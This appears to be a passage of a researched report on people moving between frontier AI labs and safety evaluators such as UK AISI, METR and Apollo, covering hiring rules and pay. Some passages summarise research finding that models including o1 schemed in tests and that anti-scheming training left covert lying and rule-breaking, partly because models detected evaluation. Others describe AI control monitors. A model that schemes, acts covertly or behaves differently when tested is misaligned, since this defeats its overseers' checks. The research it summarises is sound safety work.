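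He also had unusual freedom to choose his work. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do if others already had evaluations covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. About 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases at first, but by the end about 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. In his experience, good results persuaded the government to allow the institute more freedom. He was a research director, however, and a junior tester with a fixed set of models to evaluate may have had a different experience.

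Leaders who left the labs for the institute still needed the labs' goodwill. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid while testing remained voluntary. Leung moved because she believed decisions about AI should rest with a public body that represents people and is outside the companies. At the end of 2024, however, the companies still decided which models the institute could access.

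### Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

The American institute had about a tenth of the British budget and was part of NIST, an existing agency with its own scientists and customs. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. On 16 April she named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and made four other appointments.

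His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had left OpenAI more than three years earlier and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so this was an indirect move from a lab and also a move within the evaluation field. If his founding of ARC is already counted as a move out of OpenAI, he should not be counted again in 2024.

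Christiano had also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board since September 2023, the month the taskforce announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the team that became METR. Within about eight months, he, a former OpenAI manager, had ties to three of the four main evaluators. This was probably due more to how few other people had tested frontier models from outside a lab at that time than to any plan.

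In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was announced, VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge, reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. The staff objected to his association with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and with longtermism, an offshoot that gives priority to humanity's long-term future. They feared that these ties could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing, and Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

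Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, partly defended the choice. He considered Christiano extremely qualified for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the institute. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since the agency was known for careful measurement and was now supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if NIST's best scientists did quit.

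The agency never answered the objections in public. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment, but none had replied by the time it published. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. The closest thing to a reply was the April announcement, which NIST also posted. In it, Raimondo described the appointees as the best in their fields and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed the experience each of them brought, but neither mentioned any dispute.

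The claim that staff objected rests on one outlet's anonymous sources, and no official has confirmed or denied it. The outlet cited two people with direct knowledge, which is decent evidence that some employees were angry but poor evidence of how many were or whether any would have left. No NIST employee had publicly threatened to leave by the time of the announcement.

The reported objections were about Christiano's beliefs and how the department hired him. Nobody is reported to have complained that a former OpenAI manager would be testing OpenAI's models. That became a practical matter in August 2024, when the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. Christiano had left OpenAI 43 months earlier, so he was still inside PNAS's 48-month window.

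### Leaders from outside the labs

Hogarth never worked at a frontier lab, but he had a larger financial interest in one than many former employees do. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and to avoid a conflict of interest he sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed close, so the sale probably cost him a lot of money. He called it an expensive choice but the right one. Barnes had been unable to sell her OpenAI shares when she wanted to, and a rule based only on past employers would have applied to her but not to Hogarth.

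The British institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, came from inside government. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. He was still director in November 2024, when he and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models in *Our First Year*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His appointment kept the same division of labor, with an official in charge and lab alumni in senior technical jobs.

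Kelly came to the American institute from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy. She had not worked at a lab before, though she later joined one. Tabassi was already NIST's chief AI adviser. The other April 2024 appointees came from universities and elsewhere in government.

### Lab alumni in the top posts at the end of 2024

The share of top posts held by lab alumni depends on which posts are counted. The table below covers the people each institute or its parent department publicly presented as its leaders. A lab alumnus is anyone with a documented job at a frontier lab, however long ago.

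| Institute | Post | Holder | Came from | Lab alumnus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Chair | Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | No |
| UK AISI | Director | Oliver Ilott | Prime Minister's office | No |
| UK AISI | Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | OpenAI | Yes |
| UK AISI | Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| UK AISI | Research director | Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Unclear |
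| UK AISI | Research director | Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | No |
| US AISI | Director | Elizabeth Kelly | White House | No |
| US AISI | Chief technology officer | Elham Tabassi | NIST | No |
| US AISI | Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Yes (OpenAI) |
| US AISI | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Mara Campbell | Commerce Department | No |
| US AISI | Chief vision officer | Adam Russell | University of Southern California | No |
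| US AISI | Senior adviser | Rob Reich | Stanford University | No |
| US AISI | Head of international engagement | Mark Latonero | White House | No |

On this count, lab alumni held two of six top posts in Britain and one of seven in the United States. If Summerfield's work with DeepMind was a job, the British count rises to three. The figures could also be wrong if anyone left unannounced late in the year, because the last full lists date from May 2024 for Britain and April 2024 for the United States.

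There were so few posts that a single appointment moves either share by about 15 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from the number of administrators and advisers the American institute listed, and it shrinks when only technical leaders are counted. In Britain, Leung and Irving held two of the four technical posts. In the United States, Christiano held one of two, or one of three if Russell, who directed an AI research division at his university, counts as a technical leader. Neither institute was run by a former lab employee.

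The difference in how they arrived is better established. Britain's two lab alumni came directly from OpenAI and DeepMind, while none of the American leaders came directly from a frontier lab. Britain had more money and a chair whose main task was recruitment. DeepMind is also based in London, so Irving could change employers without moving. The American institute had less to offer a researcher with a secure job, and the risk of joining it soon became clear. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, when the new administration was planning layoffs at NIST.

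## Evaluator staff who joined the labs, 2024 to 2026

The first director of the American institute left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. At least four researchers have also moved from an evaluator to a lab. Three came from UK AISI and one from Apollo Research, and all four went to OpenAI. The evidence for the researchers' moves comes from a paper's title page, short profiles and a news report on another subject, so there are probably other moves that few outsiders have noticed.

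### Elizabeth Kelly and Anthropic

Kelly was an administrator, not a scientist. An official told TIME that at the White House she had worked on President Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. According to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, as director she ran the institute and coordinated its work with other AI programs in the Commerce Department and across the government.

Kelly oversaw the August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. It appears to be the last public evaluation of an Anthropic model from her time as director.

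Kelly announced on LinkedIn on 5 February 2025, about a year after her appointment, that she was leaving the institute. Her next documented job is Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic. A profile of her on the website of Concordia, an events organization, lists that job and her time at the institute and the White House, but doesn't say when she started at Anthropic. It shows no employer between the institute and Anthropic, so she probably moved directly.

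This appears to be the most sensitive of the five moves because Kelly had overseen an agreement with Anthropic before it hired her. But OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement at the same time, so Anthropic got no special treatment there. She also left two weeks after President Trump took office, when a director chosen by Biden's Commerce Secretary had little reason to expect to stay long. Judging by her title at Anthropic, she works on putting AI to good use rather than on testing models or dealing with the people who test them.

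### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) argued that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out on the way to an answer, gives people a chance to catch the model planning something harmful, and that developers could easily lose this chance by training models differently. The paper's 41 authors came from labs, evaluators, universities and other groups. The title page lists Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research.

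Fifteen months later, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI had just dismissed all three. They probably joined between July 2025 and October 2026, or slightly earlier if the title page was already out of date. A web search for Wang's start date and another for Balesni's found nothing.

Korbak had worked at a frontier lab before. In his mentor profile, *Tomek Korbak*, for MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, he says he monitors AI agents at OpenAI for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what their developers intended. He writes that he previously worked on AI control and safety cases at UK AISI and, at Anthropic, on "honesty post-training", which probably means further training to make a model more truthful. The profile has no dates, but it seems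 to list the most recent work first and ends with his doctorate at the University of Sussex, so he probably worked at Anthropic before UK AISI.

If that order is right, Korbak has moved between labs and evaluation organizations twice, from Anthropic to UK AISI and then to OpenAI. A count of moves into labs that left out his Anthropic job would make him look like an evaluator hired away by a lab. He could equally be a lab researcher who spent time in government, as Irving did.

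Balesni was a research scientist at Apollo. According to his profile on The Org, a website of company staff charts, he was based in London and studied strategic deception in frontier models. At OpenAI he continued to work on the subject of the July 2025 paper. Chan quotes a letter in which the three researchers describe Balesni as working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. Wang's record is the least detailed, since neither the title page nor the news report gives her exact post.

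The paper's author list gives a rough sense of how common such moves were. Nine of its authors worked at an evaluator in July 2025: six at UK AISI, two at Apollo and one at METR. By October 2026, three of them had gone to OpenAI, and Irving had announced that he was leaving to start a nonprofit. Barnes was still at METR and Hobbhahn at Apollo. MATS profiles list Joseph Bloom and Alan Cooney at UK AISI, though neither profile is dated and Cooney's uses the institute's old name. The ninth, Martín Soto, is unaccounted for.

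The paper is discussed here because three of its authors moved, so the loss of three out of nine in fifteen months, though high for any employer, does not show the evaluators' overall rate of turnover. Its subject was also very important to OpenAI. Six OpenAI employees were co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, who led the company's research.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had already co-authored a paper with senior people at their next employer. In a field this small, joint papers probably serve partly as job interviews, because the lab can see how an outsider thinks and the outsider can see what the lab takes seriously. That is a guess about these three, however. A few of the paper's 41 authors may have exchanged drafts while most of the others only commented. The paper also had eleven authors from Google DeepMind, almost twice as many as from OpenAI.

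### The demand for control researchers

At UK AISI, Korbak specialized in AI control, the study of how to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. For example, a developer might have another model check an agent's actions, or require a person to approve risky ones. Researchers test these defenses by having one team build them while another tries to get a harmful action past them.

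In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that no developer had control defenses in place when the institute began working on control, so its researchers had to simulate the defenses before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their agents do, but the monitors work asynchronously, so an agent does not have to wait for approval before it acts.

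This change gives a control researcher a good reason to join a lab, regardless of salary. At the institute, Korbak worked on methods that companies might one day use, while at OpenAI he could work on monitors for agents that people were already using. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes projects for the program's fellows, including studies that use production data, the records of real use, to test how well OpenAI can monitor its models. An outside evaluator would usually have to ask for such data, and the lab could refuse.

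The same page lists Ollie Matthews, previously on UK AISI's Control team, as a member of OpenAI's Alignment team, where he is interested in control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). His profile has no dates, but he had probably joined by October 2026, because the page still lists Korbak as an OpenAI employee and so was probably written before then.

The table sets out the five moves. "Probably direct" means that the sources show no other main job in between.

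| Person | Evaluator post | Lab post | Dates | Kind of move | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AISI | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | Left US AISI 5 February 2025; Anthropic start date unknown | Probably direct | Insurance Journal; Concordia |
| Tomek Korbak | Researcher on control and safety cases, UK AISI | Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI | At UK AISI July 2025; at OpenAI by October 2026 | Probably direct; also worked at Anthropic, probably before UK AISI | Korbak and colleagues; MATS; Chan |
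| Jasmine Wang | UK AISI, exact post unknown | Safety researcher, OpenAI | At UK AISI July 2025; at OpenAI by October 2026 | Probably direct | Korbak and colleagues; Chan |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist, Apollo Research | Safety researcher, OpenAI | At Apollo July 2025; at OpenAI by October 2026 | Probably direct | Korbak and colleagues; The Org; Chan |
| Ollie Matthews | Control team, UK AISI | Member of Technical Staff, Alignment team, OpenAI | Both undated; probably at OpenAI by October 2026 | Probably direct | MATS |

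### Looking for others

Nobody in the table came from METR. Five web searches for former METR staff now at a frontier lab found no names. METR keeps pages for some people who have left, with a notice that they are "no longer affiliated", but these pages don't usually show where they went. METR's page on Josh Clymer, for example, covers his work there on how AI might cause a catastrophe and his earlier job at the Center for AI Safety, but not what he did after leaving METR. The pages for two other former members of its technical staff have even less detail.

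Josh Jacobson, a former member of METR's operations staff, probably worked at Anthropic before METR rather than after. His METR profile includes Anthropic in a long list of employers without giving the order, but METR's profiles usually describe what people did before they joined. If so, he belongs with the people who moved from a lab to an evaluator, though the move may have been indirect, since the profile also lists FAR.AI and several other employers.

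The lack of recorded moves from METR to the labs is weak evidence that its staff stay away from them. Two or three engineers could have left for Google or OpenAI without anyone writing about it. METR's salaries ought to reduce such departures, but at least one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic.

Searching profiles of lab staff turns up little more. MATS's *Anthropic* has profiles of eleven mentors at the company, and none mentions METR, Apollo or either government institute. Of the eleven, Stephen McAleer came from OpenAI, Nicholas Carlini from Google DeepMind, and Fabien Roger from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Of the eighteen OpenAI mentors, only Korbak and Matthews mention an evaluator, and both name UK AISI.

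These lists suggest that labs hire most of their safety researchers from universities and other companies, but the lists are a poor basis for estimating a percentage. Mentors volunteer to supervise fellows, so they are probably more senior and sociable than their colleagues. Two-sentence profiles also leave out most of a career, and one OpenAI mentor's entry gives only a job title.

Google DeepMind's absence from the table is harder to believe. The company is in the same city as UK AISI and Apollo, and it employs many people who work on the same problems as the evaluators. It may well have hired from them without attracting attention. The researchers who went to OpenAI are better known partly because three of them publicly lost their jobs, and without that news Wang's and Balesni's moves would be much harder to document.

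This section probably also omits some former Apollo Research staff who joined labs. Apollo lists its current staff, so tracing former staff would mean comparing old copies of the list with the affiliations on later papers. Not everyone who left Apollo joined a lab; Heimersheim, for example, went to FAR.AI.

### What the movers had tested

A past job at an evaluator matters most if the person evaluated the new employer's models there. Of the four researchers, Balesni has the clearest record of doing so. He co-wrote Apollo's December 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which tested OpenAI's o1 alongside models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Apollo gave each model a goal and put it in a situation where deceiving people would help achieve that goal. Five of the six models, including o1, schemed in at least one test.

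He also co-wrote *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a joint paper by Apollo and OpenAI. OpenAI staff trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. The training made covert actions far rarer but didn't eliminate them, and some of the improvement may have come from the models detecting that they were being tested. This is the latest public work on OpenAI's models that clearly involved him before his move.

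The first paper listed OpenAI's newest model among those that schemed, and the second reported a serious weakness in OpenAI's own remedy, so neither reads like an attempt to please a future employer. The second paper does show how testing and collaboration can overlap, since Apollo was evaluating a method it had helped OpenAI study. For someone who has spent months working with a company's staff on its unreleased models, daily work may change little after joining the company.

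Korbak's case is less clear. In describing his time at UK AISI, he mentions control and safety cases, which are mostly research on methods, but no tests of a particular company's models. Matthews also worked on control. Too little is public about Wang's duties to tell whether they included such tests. This evidence does not link any of the three by name to a public evaluation of an OpenAI model, but the institute often publishes under its own name or not at all, so one of them could have tested an OpenAI model without any public record of it.

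A lab that hires a tester also gains knowledge about its rivals. UK AISI sees unreleased models from several companies. Someone who had tested an Anthropic model there would know things useful to OpenAI. A promise of confidentiality can stop that person from handing over a document, but they would still remember which approach failed. Nothing suggests that any of the five misused such knowledge. If labs came to fear it, however, they would probably show every evaluator less, including those whose staff never leave.

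### US and UK post-employment rules

American law restricts what former officials may say to the government far more than where they may work. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 207, permanently bars them from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, if they took part in it personally and substantially while in office. The bar lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year. For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not approach their old department or agency for an employer about any official business.

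The statute probably bars Kelly from ever pressing the government on Anthropic's behalf about the 2024 testing agreement, if she played a substantial part in it. If her salary put her in the senior category, she also could not contact her old agency about any of Anthropic's business for a year. But the statute did not stop her from joining the company, even the day after she left the agency. It also generally allows former officials to advise colleagues in private, so she could explain how government testers think as long as she disclosed no confidential information.

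A companion provision, section 208, requires officials who are negotiating for a job while still in office to stay out of matters that would directly and predictably affect the prospective employer's finances. METR's and Apollo's published rules don't require this of staff in job talks. Section 208 would have applied to Kelly if she had been discussing a job with Anthropic before February 2025, but there is no public evidence that she was.

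For up to two years after leaving government, former civil servants may need permission under Britain's Business Appointment Rules before starting work for an outside employer. The most senior officials must apply for any such job. Whether others must apply depends on what they did in government, including whether they had official dealings with the new employer or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The government can approve the job, attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying, or impose a waiting period.

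Both tests apply readily to UK AISI staff. A researcher who had evaluated OpenAI's unreleased models would have had official dealings with OpenAI, and one who had evaluated Anthropic's would probably have seen the secrets of an OpenAI competitor. Korbak, Wang and Matthews may therefore have needed permission, depending on their duties and terms of employment. A well-known weakness of the rules is that the government has few ways to punish someone who ignores them after leaving.

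None of the public accounts of these moves mentions an ethics ruling, a waiting period or any conditions. For the British researchers, this is little evidence that there were none. An advisory committee used to publish its advice on the most senior officials, and the Civil Service Commission took over that task in October 2025, but departments handle everyone else themselves and publish much less. The public record would look the same whether Korbak had waited three months under a formal condition or started immediately with full approval. In the American case, ethics officials usually advise employees privately.

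Neither set of rules covers METR or Apollo, whose staff are not government employees. The two organizations would have to rely on contracts. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so METR could not enforce a one-year ban on its staff joining OpenAI. English courts will enforce such a ban if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than necessary, so Apollo could more easily enforce one at its London office. Whether Balesni's contract had such a clause is not public.

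A mandatory waiting period would also make it harder for evaluators to hire. They already compete with labs for staff, and a candidate who would have to wait a year after leaving before joining a lab will ask for higher pay or take the lab job straight away. A government institute that cannot match lab pay could lose the candidate as a result. A narrower rule would do less harm. People who have tested an unreleased model could agree not to work on competing models until the model they tested has been public for some months. By then most of what they know would be out of date, and they could do other work in the meantime.

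### Leavers who went elsewhere

Many people who leave evaluation organizations do not join a lab. Michael Chen worked on policy at METR, where he advised leading developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks. He also helped with outside evaluations, including a review of one developer's report on sabotage risk from its AI agents, and contributed to a catalog of incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. METR's *Michael Chen* lists him as former policy staff.

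He now advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on AI. According to MATS's *Michael Chen*, his work there covers serious safety incidents, cyber defense and the risks of AI systems that developers use in-house, and he is also a part-time doctoral student at Oxford. Much of what he learned at METR about companies' risk reports should be useful to a state office that prepares for emergencies. If a tally counted only moves to labs, he would appear to have left the field.

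Stephen Casper stayed in academia. In April 2025 he was both a research resident at UK AISI and a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to SCAI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference on AI safety. He is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* describes him as a former resident of the institute. His is a weaker case than Chen's because a residency is a looser tie than a staff job.

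The British institute's administrators have mostly stayed in government. Transformer reported in 2025 that Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, had become interim director general for AI in the department that houses it. Beaumont went back to GCHQ, and Leung stayed on as vice-chair. Officials like Ilott can continue their careers in government, and labs have less use for them than for people who can build a monitor. Kelly, the exception among the administrators, left just after her own government changed hands.

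Irving is the most prominent researcher to leave an evaluator without joining a lab, though he could presumably have gone back to OpenAI or DeepMind. He was moving from London back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and decided to start a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He plans for it to pursue several approaches because he does not think any one of them is very likely to work.

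He now thinks there is far more room for technical safety research outside the labs than he had assumed when he left DeepMind, and the nonprofit fits that view. He is unsure whether the labs' narrow set of strategies will be enough, and independent groups could try others. He credits some of UK AISI's best work to its being an independent research organization full of talented people, and some to its place in the government.

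Irving's argument fits poorly with the departures to OpenAI. He still thinks that some research goes more smoothly inside a company. Monitoring real agents at scale may now be an example, and two of the three people who left UK AISI for OpenAI worked on control. Alignment is different, because researchers still disagree about what the problem is and can test many ideas on smaller or public models. If this distinction holds, evaluation organizations will find it hardest to keep the people whose research is closest to practical use.

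Although he was leaving, Irving wrote that he had become more optimistic about working in government, because the range of useful things a government could do about AI had recently grown enormously after seeming to shrink when he first joined. He planned to stay on as an adviser to the institute, and he invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job.

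## Evaluators hire from the labs and compete for staff, 2025 to 2026

At least three people left frontier labs for METR between September 2025 and the end of 2026: an economist from OpenAI, a safety researcher from Anthropic, and another from Google DeepMind. METR would like to hire many more people like them, but it cannot offer shares, and new laws on AI audits will soon lead other organizations to compete for the same candidates.

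### Tom Cunningham

Tom Cunningham had an unusual background for an evaluator. He has a doctorate in economics from the London School of Economics, taught in Stockholm, and worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. He then joined OpenAI's Economic Research team, where he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

He left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated over its economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The article focuses on accusations that OpenAI censored its findings to play down AI's negative effects, and links at least two departures to the dispute.

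MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists Cunningham among the senior people who had recently left, along with Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research. It attributes several of these exits to disagreements over resources and research priorities as OpenAI concentrated on ChatGPT, without saying which. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that foundational work still gets most of the company's computing power and investment. That may satisfy a researcher who wanted more computing power, but it doesn't address an economist's belief that the company will not publish unwelcome results.

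The Org's *Tom Cunningham* lists him at METR from October 2025 and at OpenAI until November, so the two jobs overlap. The November date is probably a mistake, since a September exit fits an October start. Cunningham confirms in a CV on his website that the OpenAI job came first.

At METR he works on time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete by the time they take a skilled person. METR's best-known chart shows this length doubling about every seven months over six years. He also models recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

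Another researcher has left METR for OpenAI to work on that same subject. In a post the day before starting the new job, they said they had had about 1.7 good years at METR and would have turned down lab offers for many other roles. They wanted to tell the world whether recursive self-improvement was imminent, and thought they could model it better at OpenAI. They also posted some opinions that might be hard to express later.

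METR has therefore lost at least one researcher to a lab, in addition to the five people who left the government institutes and Apollo. The reason given is plausible, because much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October 2026 assessment showed. Someone at OpenAI can see such evidence about OpenAI, but the company may decide how much of it reaches the public, and Cunningham's departure shows that this can cause problems.

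### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

On 11 September 2026, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from people's instructions or intentions. Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic. Engels had been on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. He worked there on stress-testing alignment and on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Before that, he was a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's research group, where he studied the inner workings of neural networks.

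The article says both left a few days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose public resignation drew enormous attention. But Benton left before Coxon, about two weeks before 11 September, so Coxon's resignation can't have caused his exit. The resignation did lead Benton to explain his departure sooner than he had planned, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

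Benton wrote that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind its competitors would hurt it too much. He thinks that merely holding AI progress at its present pace, instead of the much faster one the companies want, could be a win, and he is optimistic that people can build the technical means to do it. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability, so they still need legal protection, and governments still need the political will to provide it.

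He doubts that such a will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see the most advanced work. A company could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin improving itself very rapidly, without the public finding out. By joining METR, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which might change the companies' incentives.

Irving gave a similar account of market pressure when he left DeepMind for the British institute, but he expected officials to use what they learned to slow the race. Benton relies more on public pressure. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are gaining in capability, to report accidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to submit to independent assessment against minimum standards. The weakness of this approach is that METR sees only what each company agrees to show it. Benton seems aware of this, since he says no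 single organization can do the job, and most of his demands would apply whether or not a company had invited METR in.

Benton was already interested in outside oversight while he was at Anthropic. In a profile on his personal website from that time, he wrote that he had spent time with the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, and remained excited about building government capacity to understand and regulate frontier AI. "Spent time" could mean a job or a few weeks' visit during his doctorate at Oxford. If it was a job, Benton has gone from an evaluator to a lab and then to another evaluator, the reverse of Korbak's probable path.

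Benton's post also helps explain why so few people make this move. He wrote that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, according to 金融界. Two lab researchers are known to have joined METR in the following five months. Even ten times that number would be less than 2% of those who signed.

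### The moves on record

William Saunders also went from OpenAI to METR. On OpenAI's alignment team, he studied how people can supervise models on tasks that are hard to check and how to interpret models' internal workings. METR's *William Saunders* lists OpenAI as his most recent employer and describes him as no longer at METR. It gives no dates, so he may have moved before 2025.

| Person | Lab post | Evaluator post | Dates | Kind of move | Sources |
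|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | Economist, Economic Research team, OpenAI | Technical staff, METR | Left OpenAI September 2025; at METR from October 2025 | Direct | eWeek; METR; The Org |
| Joe Benton | Safety team leader, Anthropic | Technical staff, METR | Left Anthropic late August 2026; announced METR job 11 September 2026 | Direct; earlier spent time at the UK taskforce | Benton; International Business Times |
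| Josh Engels | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Technical staff, METR | METR job reported 11 September 2026; on METR's staff page by November 2026 | Direct | MATS; International Business Times |
| William Saunders | Alignment team, OpenAI | Technical staff, METR; since left | Undated | Probably direct | METR |

Benton's start date at METR is uncertain. The November 2026 copy of METR's staff page lists 25 technical staff, including Engels but not Benton. Another copy, on METR's website, lists 27, including Benton. If that copy is later, as seems likely, METR added him to the page about three months after he left Anthropic.

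All four people in the table went to METR, but Apollo and UK AISI may also have hired from the labs in these years. METR's hires from the labs are easier to identify because its staff biographies name previous employers. Benton and Engels also announced their moves to make a political point, while a researcher who moved for more interesting work would have had no reason to tell the press.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, calls these staff moves a revolving door and looks for them across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1. One example is Page Hedley, chief executive and co-founder of Guidelight, who was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley has also worked at a Georgetown University research center and at Longview Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, so the move was probably indirect. Another example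 is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Dattani's posts connect METR with another nonprofit, not with a lab. They fit Bak-Coleman's wider complaint, that the same people and donors recur throughout the field, better than the complaint about staff moving between evaluators and companies. Both complaints can be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, a ban on owning Anthropic shares would not address two evaluators having the same funder and overlapping boards.

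### Where METR finds its staff

Before Benton and Engels joined, METR had hired few people from safety jobs anywhere, according to Barnes. In an undated forum discussion, she estimated that only two or three of its employees had been working full time on technical AI safety when METR hired them. She tracks this because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

Another participant recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, and named fourteen of them, including Barnes. Chris Painter, now METR's president, had worked on debate at OpenAI in 2019. Lawrence Chan had been at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI at a large grant-making foundation since at least 2018. The participant argued that most of these people would probably be working on a related project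 if METR did not exist.

Barnes answered almost name by name. She said Painter's work on debate had been a part-time contract with her, and that before METR he had mostly done policy work and worked at a company called Alvea. Several others, she said, had come straight from university or had never held a full-time technical safety job. She accepted Chan as a fair example and added David Rein, whom her critic had missed. She also conceded that her first wording was overstated and edited it.

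By then Barnes was counting specialists whom METR had taken from comparable jobs, while her critic was counting people who cared about AI safety and could have worked on it in other ways. A third participant thought technical skill was the wrong thing to count, because people who can start organizations or explain the problem to the public are scarcer.

Barnes's narrower count is the useful one for understanding the competition with the labs, and her best evidence compared Anthropic's experienced safety researchers with METR's entire staff. From memory, she named about thirty people at Anthropic with earlier experience in technical safety, and she expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. Twenty-one had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked in universities or nonprofits. Even allowing for those errors, Anthropic had hired almost as many experienced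 safety researchers as METR had employees.

The exchange also shows that METR recruited from foundations that fund AI safety work. Besides Cotra, it hired Kit Harris, who had spent seven years at Longview, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors. In the period Barnes was describing, METR may have had closer staff ties to these foundations than to the labs. Her figure is now out of date because Benton and Engels, who both came from full-time technical safety jobs, would nearly double it.

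### Salaries and shares

In March, METR (2026) advertised a research post paying $285,548 to $503,116 a year. An advertisement for someone to run evaluations gave almost the same range. In an undated listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR offered $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. If the lower range is older, as seems likely, METR has raised both ends by more than 10%. Its careers page also lists a retirement match of up to 8% of salary, 21 weeks of parental leave, and lunch and dinner at the office.

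UK AISI caps salaries below its senior leaders at £145,000, which converts to less than the bottom of METR's range. Most technical jobs pay less in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area, but that doesn't make the institute's pay more attractive to a British researcher choosing between it and DeepMind's London office.

METR's comparison with the top labs covers only base salary. Painter told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include stock, which can be the larger part. If a lab matched METR's top salary and added $2 million in shares, handed over across four years, the job would be worth about $1 million a year, twice what METR pays, and more if the share price rose. These figures are hypothetical, but they are modest compared with the packages worth millions of dollars that some UK AISI staff have given up.

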